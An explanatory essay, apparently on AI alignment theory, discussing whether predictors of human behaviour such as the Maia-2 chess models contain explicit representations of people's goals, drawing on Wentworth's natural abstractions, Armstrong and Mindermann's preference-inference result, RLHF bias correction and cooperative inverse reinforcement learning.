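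As in the earlier calculation about brains, learning what is specific to one person takes a lot of data. *Matilda* cites earlier work in which researchers retrained Maia on one player's games and gained 4 to 5 points, but only with at least 5,000 games from that player. With about 1,000 games, the general model was often better.

In Orseau and colleagues' terms, the Maia networks are devices, since each maps a chess position directly to probabilities for the next move. But they learned from people who were pursuing a goal, so they would predict the moves of a player bribed to lose badly, much as Kasparov's rating would predict his results badly if he were bribed.

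### What a predictor of chess players contains

A direct mapping could still have something like goals or beliefs inside it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined Maia-2, which takes the players' ratings as input along with the position. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder from a weak player and the best move from a strong one. They wanted to know whether the network fails to represent the relevant threat when predicting a weak player, or represents it and predicts that the player won't deal with it.

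Linear probes are simple classifiers trained to detect a fact from a network's internal activity. Probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, were right about 96% of the time, and this barely changed between the lowest rating and the highest. Probes trained at one rating also worked at others. So the network still represents the threat when it predicts that a beginner will miss it.

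Changing these representations changed the prediction. Jiao and colleagues found the features linked to each fact with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. When predicting the weakest players' moves, Maia-2 originally chose the best move in 14.4% of positions. Strengthening the linked features raised this share to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%. Retraining just the final layer, which turns the internal activity into a move, raised it to 82.8%.

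The network thus represents the state of the board separately from what a player of a given strength will do about it. To model the player's beliefs, it would also need to represent the board as the player sees it. Jiao and colleagues did not look for such a representation, because all their probes concerned the actual position. Their results fit equally well with a network that in effect represents "she hasn't noticed the threat" and with one that has learned how players at her rating tend to move.

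Tang and colleagues had earlier found that Maia-2's internal estimate of the whole position's strength does change with the player's rating, while its representation of facts that do not depend on skill stays the same. This estimate is the closest thing in Maia-2 to a measure of the player's progress towards their goal. It might reflect how the position looks to a player of that level, or only how such players' games usually end. The designers also trained Maia-2 to predict who would win, so predicting moves is not the only reason it came to represent winning.

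Language models are harder to examine in this way. Jiao and colleagues point out that their experiments do not show that language models adapt to skill by the same mechanism, and that asking one to imitate a novice may not produce a faithful imitation. Even clear evidence that a language model represents what people believe or want would not answer McGregor and Chrisley's question. Their ultra-scientist had to develop such concepts from physics, whereas a language model learns from text in which people constantly explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and wants. Maia's training data contain no such explanations, so Maia is the better test, though only for one game with one known goal.

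### Brain recordings

None of the predictors so far uses data from inside the person. The Centaur study includes brain data, but as something for the model to predict rather than as an input. Binz and colleagues scanned the brains of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a two-step task. The first choice usually leads to the expected place, and wherever it leads, a second choice may bring a reward. Someone who plans will consider whether the route was the usual one, while someone who acts from habit will tend to repeat whatever came before a reward.

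The researchers used Centaur's internal activity to predict activity in each region of the participants' brains. Centaur's internal activity predicted it better than Llama's did, and much better than the internal variables of a conventional psychological model. Training on behaviour alone had therefore given Centaur internal states that track brain activity. But this does not show whether brain scans would improve predictions of people's choices. To test mechanistic access, researchers would have to add the recordings to the predictor's inputs, measure how far its loss falls, and then check whether adding a variable such as subjective value lowers it further.

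Centaur's loss on these tasks is 0.44 nats, or about 0.63 bits, per choice, so even a perfect recording of the brain could reduce it by no more than that. Scans that average activity over whole regions would presumably reduce it much less, since they are very far from capturing the state of every synapse.

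## Whether human goals would stay explicit in a superhuman world model

Researchers can read the state of the chessboard from Maia-2 with simple classifiers, so the board is explicit in that network. A far more capable predictor of people would also have to contain information about their goals, but its accuracy alone would not show that this information was as easy to find. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth examined this problem in *Alignment By Default* (2020).

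Wentworth imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It predicts everything they will do, including what they will say about their values, so in one sense it contains everything there is to know about those values. But it contains them only as the people themselves do, in an enormously complicated arrangement of molecules. Identifying the values would require a rule for reading them off the molecules, which Wentworth calls the embedding, and the simulation does not include one. The rule can be short for one model and immensely long for another that predicts equally well, so predictive power alone does not identify what people value.

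In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth gives a much smaller example, the bacterium E. coli, which swims towards sugar by following the rise in its concentration. Biologists talk about the bacterium's goals and its model of the world, but their working models are simple dynamical systems, sometimes with feedback loops. Wentworth says they have no way to recover a goal from those dynamics.

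### Why networks learn "tree"

A molecular simulation of a forest also has no entry for "tree". But many neural networks trained only to predict their data do have something like one, which may be a single neuron or a direction in the activity of a few neurons. Wentworth points out that this happens across various network designs and datasets, so something must make the embedding short in practice.

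Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured. The concept keeps only the information about a clump of matter that is relevant far away. The exact position of a molecule in the trunk makes no detectable difference a hundred metres off, because the random motion of the air in between hides its effect. A network can therefore predict distant things from this summary alone. A molecular simulation doesn't need the summary because it tracks every molecule, but Wentworth expects no real machine to have that capacity any time soon.

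He thought "human" was a natural abstraction in the same way, and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

In later comments on the post, he distinguished human values from their inputs, and said nearly everyone he had talked to about the post had missed this distinction. He was confident that the inputs, the things people care about such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less sure about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the category of trees does. The misreading is understandable, since the post attaches the 70% to human values.

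On the corrected view, a model that predicts the commuter would probably have explicit variables for trains and offices, but might have none for her wish to catch the 8.25. Kenton and colleagues' test could still find an agent in a model that includes a train and a departure time.

A reviewer of the post agreed that learners converge, but attributed this partly to biases they share, such as expecting patterns to recur and to be localised in space and time. We can form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", but it would never be the first to come to mind, so the reviewer thinks naturalness is a matter of degree. The networks Wentworth had in mind also learned largely from pictures and text that people had made, so their resemblance to us is weaker evidence about a predictor that learns from brain scans or particle measurements.

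### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have since made part of the idea precise in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

Suppose the observations come in parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$. A latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* over these parts if it meets two conditions:

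$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_j P(X_j \mid \Lambda) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda = f_j(X_j) \text{ for every } j$$

The first condition, mediation, means the parts are independent once we know $\Lambda$. The second, redundancy, means we can recover $\Lambda$ from any one part. Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature from any sizeable chunk, and once we know it, studying the molecules in one chunk gives us practically no information about those in a distant chunk.

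The theorem concerns two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. It assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of both, and that each has a latent that makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of any such latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

The proof uses the fact that Bob's latent makes the two parts independent, so it must contain any information they share. If Alice can recover her latent from either part alone, that latent is shared information, so Bob's latent must determine it. For the converse, suppose Bob uses $X_1$ as his latent. This is allowed because once he knows $X_1$, he cannot learn anything more about it from $X_2$. Alice's latent can then be a function of his only if she can recover it from $X_1$. The same argument with $X_2$ gives the other half of the redundancy condition.

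Real latents meet these conditions only approximately. If Bob's latent leaves $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits of dependence between the parts, and either part leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}} \mid \Lambda_{\text{Bob}}) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about her latent when we know his. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. One batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The bound is then about 0.12 bits, so anyone who knows the coin's bias can nearly always say which side won.

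### A party in separate errands

Suppose a woman is organising a party for Saturday. She books a hall and orders a cake on Monday, then emails her friends and borrows thirty chairs on Tuesday. Let $X_1$ be Monday's errands and $X_2$ Tuesday's, and let Alice's latent be the plan, which could be a party on any of seven evenings or no party. If all eight possibilities are equally likely, the plan contains 3 bits of information.

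Suppose that knowing either day's errands leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the plan, and that Bob's variables explain all but 0.05 bits of the connection between the two days. Then his variables leave at most 0.25 bits of uncertainty about the plan, so they determine almost all of it, whether they describe wants, nerve cells or particles.

The result depends on how we divide up her week. If we treat each errand as a separate part, redundancy fails when she buys a pint of milk, because we can't infer the plan from that errand alone. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large bundles, since each bundle is then more likely to be enough to infer the plan.

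Mediation may fail as well. If her car breaks down, the errands run late on both days, and the plan does not explain the delay. The plan is then not a natural latent, because a natural latent would have to include the car. But Bob's variables still determine the plan, since that half of the proof only requires that each day's errands reveal it.

Even then, Bob's variables determine "a party on Saturday" but not her reason for it. She may want the party on her friend's birthday and wrongly believe that the birthday is on Saturday. Every errand would reflect the same mixture of belief and desire, much as the second job application fitted two different accounts of what the applicant believed.

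### Computable but not necessarily explicit

The theorem guarantees only that the plan is a function of the predictor's variables, and a function can be very long or very slow to compute. For example, the prime factors of a large number are a function of that number, but someone who has the number may still be unable to find them. The proof relies on such a case. When Bob uses $X_1$ as his latent, his "explanation" of the week is a complete record of Monday. The date of the party is a function of that record, but the record may have no simple part that represents it. The plan could therefore be embedded in the predictor's model without being explicit, as values are in the molecular simulation.

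Wentworth and Lorell go further, but only informally. They expect that a system that predicts some observations from others, with limited capacity at some point in between, will often represent natural latents as an intermediate step. They also expect systems to track natural latents when they have to avoid relying on any single input. In their yearly research update, *The Plan* (2025), they write that their mathematics covers what information a system has to pass on, but reveals much less about how to represent it.

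The requirement that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities is hard to meet when Bob is a Martian. If he reads the woman's brain on Sunday night and can calculate the whole week, both days' errands are certain for him. Events that are certain are independent of everything, so he needs no latent to connect them. The plan is certain for him too, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether he has a variable for it. The theorem is informative about a predictor that is still unsure what she will do.

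### A machine that thinks in quantum fields

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth describes what he thinks would follow if natural abstraction failed. In the discussion of the post, he gives the extreme example of an AI that models the whole world directly in quantum fields. Humans and their concepts are embedded in its model because it simulates humans, but it never uses those concepts to reason. Anyone giving it a goal would have to specify that goal at the level of the fields.

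Another participant objected that such an AI could surely use human concepts when it had to, just as graduate physicists can solve mechanics problems without relativity. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, replied that the AI would have no reason to. It could simulate what would happen after each sound its loudspeaker might make, then play the sounds that led to the outcome it was aiming for. It could pass an exam by simulating the examiner, without considering what the questions meant.

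This reply assumes that the AI can search all the possible sounds as well as simulate their effects. In Ho and colleagues' example of Grace and Harold, even ten-word messages from a small vocabulary were too many to try. An AI that could simulate any one conversation, but not all of them, would gain from knowing what the listener wanted.

Another participant argued that to predict the next word of a philosopher's book, the AI would have to simulate the philosopher and then translate the fields back into words. It would do this constantly during training and become good at it. This is a reason to expect the AI to represent words explicitly, because it has to produce them. It is a much weaker reason to expect the AI to represent goals explicitly, because training tests whether it predicts the right words, not whether it identifies the philosopher's motives.

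### How strange the concepts would be

Wentworth attributes Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimism to a belief that natural abstraction fails, and that an AI's concepts will therefore be fundamentally alien to ours, at least in the places that matter. He quotes Yudkowsky's earlier claim that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth thinks there is perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that this view is right.

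Yudkowsky's comment under the post is more qualified. He expects some noticeable overlap with human concepts where an AI is purely predicting the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts about action, and least in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, an AI without anything like effort may have no notion of "easy to understand", and might instead sort problems by how well seven kinds of method work on them. He considers human values heavily reflective. He guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether training can reliably aim an AI at a target at all.

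The point about reflection applies most clearly to concepts an AI uses for itself. A commenter on the same post argued that he could learn what an alien species values or finds easy to understand without using the machinery he uses to reflect on himself. For a predictor of people, human values would likewise be facts about something outside the predictor.

Another commenter went further and expected efficient models of anything closely tied to human behaviour to include human values as "somewhat explicit variables", because people are agent-like enough that treating them as pursuing goals saves computation. The commenter also counted values that people profess but do not act on, because people use these to model themselves. A predictor that had worked out what a person was struggling to say about her values could better predict her failed attempts to say it, just as someone who knows the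 right answer to a maths problem can better predict students' mistakes. The argument is plausible, but it applies only to predictors that need to be efficient.

*Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) gives a reason to expect the predictor to have an explicit concept that is subtly different from ours. Suppose it must predict what a man will call a tree. A good fake can fool him, so the predictor needs a model of how he decides, including his mistakes. It has much less use for the concept of what is actually a tree, as he would understand it after endless study of biology. By the same reasoning, a predictor of the party organiser would represent the Saturday she is working towards, and have little use for the date she would choose if she knew the correct birthday.

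The post suggests that a superhuman AI might keep some humanlike concepts for predicting humans and use much stranger ones for everything else. Maia-2 already separates the facts from a person's response to them, since it represents a threat even when it predicts that a beginner will miss it. But the post says the stranger concepts might become good enough to predict people too, which would make the humanlike ones unnecessary. According to the post, the stranger concepts will probably diverge further from ours as capability grows.

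This expectation is a judgement that the post doesn't support with measurements. The post notes that most neurons in language models look like gibberish, but suggests that better tools will probably explain much of that. Interpretability has since advanced, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning a model's internal activity into text, though it still describes that activity as difficult to understand. If researchers fail to find a goal inside a network, the cause may be limited tools rather than strange concepts.

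### Too many natural abstractions

Charlie Steiner, who doubts that people are agents, raises the opposite worry. People talk about each other in many ways, and use "human values" for several different concepts. If none of these concepts is a natural abstraction, a predictor may not learn any of them. But if one is, Steiner thinks it just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and there may even be a continuum of them. The structure of the world would then mostly, but not completely, determine which concept a predictor learns. Steiner also notes that neural networks tend not to learn a second way to solve a problem once they have learned one, so the concept a network learns may depend on where its training started.

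Wentworth and Lorell's theorem only partly solves the problem. Any two natural latents over the same parts are functions of each other, so there is essentially only one for a given choice of parts. But there are many ways to choose the parts. Adragna, a researcher, points out on the forum LessWrong that in a collection of dogs, each subset may have its own natural latent. Ten dogs have 1,013 subsets of two or more. Similarly, a predictor might infer a party from one week's errands, a wish for company from a year of evenings, and a custom of celebrating birthdays from the habits of a whole town. It could represent any of these explicitly and leave the others embedded.

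*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. An abstraction is more natural if more of the efficient algorithms for learning about the world favour it, and if it has a simpler embedding in most efficient models. According to the post, AI systems will probably use the most natural abstractions. It tentatively suggests that the most natural abstraction of human values would be a minimal model of what their various ideal versions have in common.

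A commenter objected that the reply seems to concede Steiner's point, because the values we would want an AI to learn are not the ones it would naturally learn. The reply is still useful for predicting what the model contains. A ranking by naturalness could indicate which account of the party organiser was likely to be explicit, even if she would not choose that account herself. But nobody has yet calculated such a ranking for concepts of human goals, and it concerns efficient learners, so it gives little guidance about a predictor that doesn't need to be efficient.

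### Unlimited and merely superhuman computers

The quantum-field AI has unlimited computing power, unlike the predictors that Wentworth expects to learn natural abstractions. The gas-in-a-box example in *The Plan* helps show that limited computing power and limited knowledge have different effects.

Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion. Even if the uncertainty only doubled each time, an error of one part in $10^{20}$ would become as large as the motion itself after about 67 collisions, which take far less than a microsecond in ordinary air. Because even a superintelligence would have some uncertainty about a real gas, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that it could soon do no better than a forecast based on the gas's total energy, number of particles and volume.

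Those three numbers are therefore sufficient, but a predictor with unlimited computing power would not need to represent them. It could make the same forecast by simulating every starting state that fitted its measurements and averaging the results. Summarizing the state with those numbers loses nothing useful when the predictor's knowledge is limited, but the predictor has a reason to do so only if its computing power is limited too.

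A person retains far more information than a gas does. A woman's plan for Saturday lasts for days, while the jostling of individual molecules in her body leaves no trace, so a forecast of her week would have to reflect the plan in some way. But her accent, her bad knee and her grudge against a caterer last too, so a summary sufficient to predict her would contain much more than her goals.

Suppose a predictor is vastly superhuman but limited, and can store and simulate a million human brains in full. At the earlier rough figure of $10^{14}$ bits each, that takes $10^{20}$ bits. A million brains is only about one person in 8,000, and the party depends on a baker, a bus driver, thirty guests and whoever else wants the hall. For nearly everyone, the predictor would need a shorter description. "A party for thirty in the hall on Saturday" might take 100 bits, a trillion times fewer than a brain.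 A second reviewer of *Alignment By Default* summarized the argument as covering only models too limited to include anything like an accurate simulation of human brains. The pressure to use shorter descriptions comes from a fixed limit on what the predictor can store and calculate before it needs the answer. The speed prior's penalty for running time would be too small to have this effect.

Such a limit favours short summaries, but they may differ from the ones we use. Wentworth expects AIs to use the kinds of concepts that a human could use until their hardware can hold concepts too large for a human brain. A predictor with hardware that large might replace "she wants a party on Saturday" with thousands of variables for her mood and her relations with each guest. It might then need a short calculation to get her plan from those variables, instead of storing the plan as one of them, so a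 goal could gradually become less explicit.

The predictor's senses also affect whether human goals would stay explicit. *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests that for any abstraction, someone could build an observer whose senses would keep it from ever forming that abstraction. An observer that can't detect colour, for example, will not arrive at "blue". The post's examples are mostly observers with poorer senses than ours, whereas a predictor with mechanistic access would have richer ones. If Churchland is right that beliefs and desires do not match anything neat in the brain, such a predictor's most efficient concepts might be categories of brain activity for which we have no words. A predictor that saw only the errands would not have that alternative, and "party on Saturday" would be one of the shortest ways to connect the cake with the chairs.

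## What the answer means for learning what people want

A machine that acts on a woman's behalf has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, so that it can help her without repeating those mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that accurate prediction is not enough to do this. They asked what an observer could conclude about a person's reward function if it already had a complete table of what she would do in every situation. Such an observer could predict her perfectly and would learn nothing more by watching her.

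### Cake eight times in ten

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's behaviour into two parts. A reward function represents what she wants, and a *planner* turns any reward function into behaviour. All her good sense, forgetfulness and bias belong to the planner. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if together they produce exactly what she does.

Suppose a canteen offers a woman cake or fruit each day, and over ten days she takes cake eight times. A perfect predictor knows in advance that she will take fruit on days four and nine. Several accounts of what she wants fit these choices.

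| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cake, except on days four and nine | Fully rational: takes what she wants most | Leave her choices alone |
| Fruit, except on days four and nine | Fully anti-rational: takes what she wants least | Swap her pudding every day |
| Nothing in particular | Indifferent: follows a fixed routine | Anything at all |
| Cake | Takes fruit when her boss is watching | Bring cake to her desk |
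| Fruit | Gives in when she sees the cake | Move the cake out of sight |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rational, anti-rational and indifferent accounts degenerate because anyone can construct them for any behaviour. The rational account rewards her for whatever she does, which is the same method used earlier to describe any device as an agent. The anti-rational account reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner. In the indifferent account, the planner ignores the reward and reproduces her behaviour. Her friends would give explanations like the boss or the temptation, and these two call for opposite kinds of help.

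The labels "agent" and "device" don't help to choose. The fully rational account describes a perfect agent and the indifferent one describes a device, and they predict the same ten lunches. The test by Orseau and colleagues runs into the same difficulty. Suppose the predictor doesn't know in advance which days are which. If she wants cake and errs at an unknown rate, the test's formula gives her ten choices a probability of

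$$\frac{1}{11}\binom{10}{8}^{-1} = \frac{1}{495}.$$

If she wants fruit, she took the best option twice instead of eight times. But $\binom{10}{2}$ is also 45, so the probability is again 1 in 495. It is also 1 in 495 for a device that takes cake at some unknown fixed rate. The odds are therefore even between agent and device, and between a love of cake and a love of fruit. Anyone who dismisses the fruit account is assuming that she errs less than half the time. That assumption is usually sensible, but her choices can't confirm it, and it would be wrong about many people who are trying to give up smoking.

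A wrong guess can do harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever a helper does, under some reward function its behaviour is at least half as bad as the worst possible. In the canteen, suppose each pudding is worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. The worst mistake is to serve a pudding worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which leaves her 2 worse off. Always serving cake risks that loss of 2, while tossing a coin limits her average loss to 1, and no rule can guarantee a smaller loss.

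### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The weight $2^{-\ell}$ used earlier for descriptions of length $\ell$ makes that preference exact. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't work here.

Applying the planner in a compatible pair to the reward function gives a program for the woman's behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each degenerate pair is just that description plus a few extra lines, such as "ignore the reward and do this". The degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as any pair can be. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function also takes very few bits, so any sensible account of her has an exact opposite of nearly the same length.

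Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to state how much of each choice is bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to include how far off each price was. It would also depend on who gave it, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about what is rational when an experimenter argues with them.

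If the sensible account is 50 bits longer than the indifferent one, the odds against it are about $10^{15}$ to 1. Observing more choices would never change those odds, because the two accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation.

Some obvious repairs fail too. Penalising slow programs, as the speed prior does, doesn't exclude the indifferent account, which runs as fast as the behaviour it reproduces. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate accounts, but a combination of two of them could still satisfy the requirement, for example by treating the woman as indifferent on some days and perfectly rational on the others. The theorem does depend on the programming language used to measure length. The sensible account could be the shortest in a language designed for the purpose, but there is no agreed definition of which languages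 are reasonable.

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions", as the paper calls them, are about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A Martian with a perfect model of every human would have no reason to hold them.

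If we make only weak assumptions about how a person chooses, we can learn little about what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still finding out what serves her best. If we assume only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning roughly that her average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, then in general we can learn only her preferred action in each situation. If the canteen also sold yoghurt, we could learn that cake was her favourite but not what she would want if the cake ran out. We can recover the rest of her preferences if we assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, so that she chooses better options more often according to a definite formula. But she would then have to estimate the value of every option exactly, which the paper concedes is a poor description of people with limited powers of thought.

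### Looking inside the person

A predictor with mechanistic access can see how a person arrives at a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to test whether this solves the problem. Alice has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice chooses to call and compare hands rather than fold.

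She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't hold the pair. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold it. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Knowing the program in her head could show which one she has. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below a half.

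Reading her wishes off the program works only if the variable called "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning. A programmer's labels might be trustworthy, but brains have no labels. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to a system. Black-box access gives its outputs for every input. White-box access adds its inner workings. Structured white-box access adds labels that show which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. Nozick's Martians have complete white-box access to us, but no labels.

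Several sets of labels can fit the same workings. If two parts of a system both receive observations and both feed a third part that acts, an observer can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram. The observer could also shrink both parts to mere channels and assign everything else to the part that acts, which gives the indifferent planner again. A preference for simplicity tends to favour this last set of labels because it needs fewer boundaries than a sensible one.

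One objection is that the shortest description of a person might separate her goals after all, because good descriptions of complicated things reuse their parts and preferences are a very useful part to have. For example, ice hockey teams swap ends between periods. A description that separates what a team is trying to do from how it plays needs only one line changed at the swap, while a description that mixes the two needs changes throughout. This is a fair point about what a machine would find inside people, and it fits with the reasons for expecting a limited predictor to keep goals explicit. But the split that shortens a description most doesn't have to match the line we would draw between a want and a weakness. The shortest account of the woman in the canteen might have one part for everything that draws her to sugar and another for everything that makes her worry, and someone would still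 have to decide which part reflects what she really wants.

Armstrong thinks this is partly an empirical question. In the optimistic case, a few requirements would let an algorithm sort a brain into recognisable parts. He suggests, for example, that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs and that shouting and a red face usually mean anger. In the pessimistic case, beliefs, preferences and biases are so tangled that even many examples would not be enough to separate them. Brain recordings are too limited to show which case holds.

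### Where the missing assumption can come from

If behaviour can't supply the assumption, examples of behaviour paired with known reward functions might. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on such examples to infer the reward function directly from behaviour, without a theory of how people choose. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the goal without picking anything up, so a machine that imitated them made no progress. A machine trained on the inferred rewards closed on average 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

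The method doesn't need to label the demonstrator an agent, but it does need many examples of the same kind of behaviour with known rewards. In these experiments, the researchers had programmed the rewards themselves. With people, this is possible only in small matters. An experimenter can tell volunteers to reach a station by nine and record how they go wrong, but can't assign them what they want from life.

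Most methods instead assume a particular theory of how people choose. Schwarzer and colleagues review proofs that a wrong theory almost always leads to a wrong reward function, and that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the theory can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

Language models learn from people mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well on it. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

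$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the answers and $\beta$ stands for how reliably the person picks the better one. This is a planner and a reward function, so RLHF as people practise it already contains a small goal-based model of the person. Developers normally use one $\beta$ for every comparison.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lets $\beta$ vary. For each comparison, another language model estimates the probability that the chosen answer reflects a known cognitive bias, and the higher the estimate, the less the comparison counts. One of these biases appears in the psychologists' example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but that is impossible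 because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Horter and colleagues trained models on simulated feedback in which the biased answer won three times out of four. With a constant $\beta$, the model gave the sound answer 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before this training. With the judge's estimates instead, it did so 67.6% of the time. These estimates supplied the missing assumption, and the gains depended on their accuracy. The model improved by more than 80 percentage points on every bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, and by at most 1 point on the four where the judge was close to guessing. For some biases the judge's scores were reversed, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and correct them. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's flipped reward, where noticing the wrong sign also takes outside information.

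Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a machine overrules what people chose. They defend the method by applying it only to mistakes that psychologists have long documented. This defence is strong for the Linda problem, where the laws of probability determine the right answer, but much weaker for cake. A judge could classify choosing cake eight times in ten as a bias towards immediate pleasure and train a model to recommend fruit, but no law would show that the woman was wrong.

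### A game that needs a second player

Another approach makes the person's wants part of the problem from the start. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot shouldn't adopt the reward function it infers as its own. A robot that learns from a man's mornings that he wants coffee should want him to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself. They also argue that watching an expert work efficiently is often a poor way to learn, because a good teacher slows down, explains and shows what to do when something goes wrong.

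They therefore define a game with two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. This reward depends on the state of the world $s$, on both players' actions, and on a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as the human acts.

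In their example, the human can make two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1 - \theta$. Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.53 and that the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the human makes what she values most, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.06. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is above a half, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 47.7 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gets only 1. But a robot that understands this as a hint that she has no strong preference will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.06 at first and gains 2.3 later.

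The robot can take the human's choice to make one of each as a hint only because the game describes the human as someone who knows $\theta$ and wants the robot to learn it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that modelled the human as part of the environment, and they consider the difference crucial for representing the human's incentive to teach. A robot that modelled the human as a device could still learn from past cases that people who make one of each go on to use fifty of each. But the game also defines the robot's aim by $\theta$, so if the model of the human has no $\theta$, the robot has nothing to maximise.

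Later work relaxed the assumption that the human is rational but still modeled her as a player in the game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human already knows everything relevant to reduce the calculation by an exponential factor. Its method also allows for a human who doesn't act rationally and may make mistakes, but it still assigns her a $\theta$.

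Steiner objects that nothing outside the game identifies the human player. The game's designers choose the player for the robot. A real robot receives camera images and keystrokes, and the process that produces them is the whole universe. A weak robot can model only a small part of that process, and the part may not correspond to a person. A stronger robot could model the woman at the keyboard, the advertisement she saw at breakfast and the colleague who borrowed her desk. If it were free to choose whatever "player" best explained the keystrokes, it might choose the whole office instead of the woman.

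### The artificial intentional stance

Steiner calls the missing piece an artificial intentional stance. It would let a machine describe people as possible partners with wants. He thinks the machine's best way of predicting the world, which he calls its native ontology, won't provide this.

Steiner expects better predictors to model people less as agents, so a description of what people want has to differ from the machine's best predictor. He also doubts that training for efficiency would produce such a description. People may well use the intentional stance because it is efficient, but their psychological theories have changed over the centuries, so several theories must be efficient enough. He would ask a predictor that knew the position of every particle in his body to model him by his own standards of what counts as wanting something.

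The description must also cover much more than the person. In *The AI is the model*, Charlie Steiner considers his own wish to go to the gym. He doesn't want any particular arrangement of atoms, so a machine that represented "Charlie" and "wants" but described everything else in its native ontology couldn't represent what he wants. It would also need "go" and "gym". He borrows the biological term *umwelt*, the world as a given creature perceives it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb on and warm mammals, which it detects by smell and temperature. The commuter's contains the 8.25, the office and being late, and a machine would need all of these to represent what she is trying to do.

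Finally, Steiner thinks that the machine has to learn this description from what people say about themselves and each other. The description has to be detailed enough to capture what matters, but not so detailed that it no longer shows people as wanting anything. The machine also has to use it when choosing actions, since even a perfect account of human wants would be useless if it didn't affect the machine's plans.

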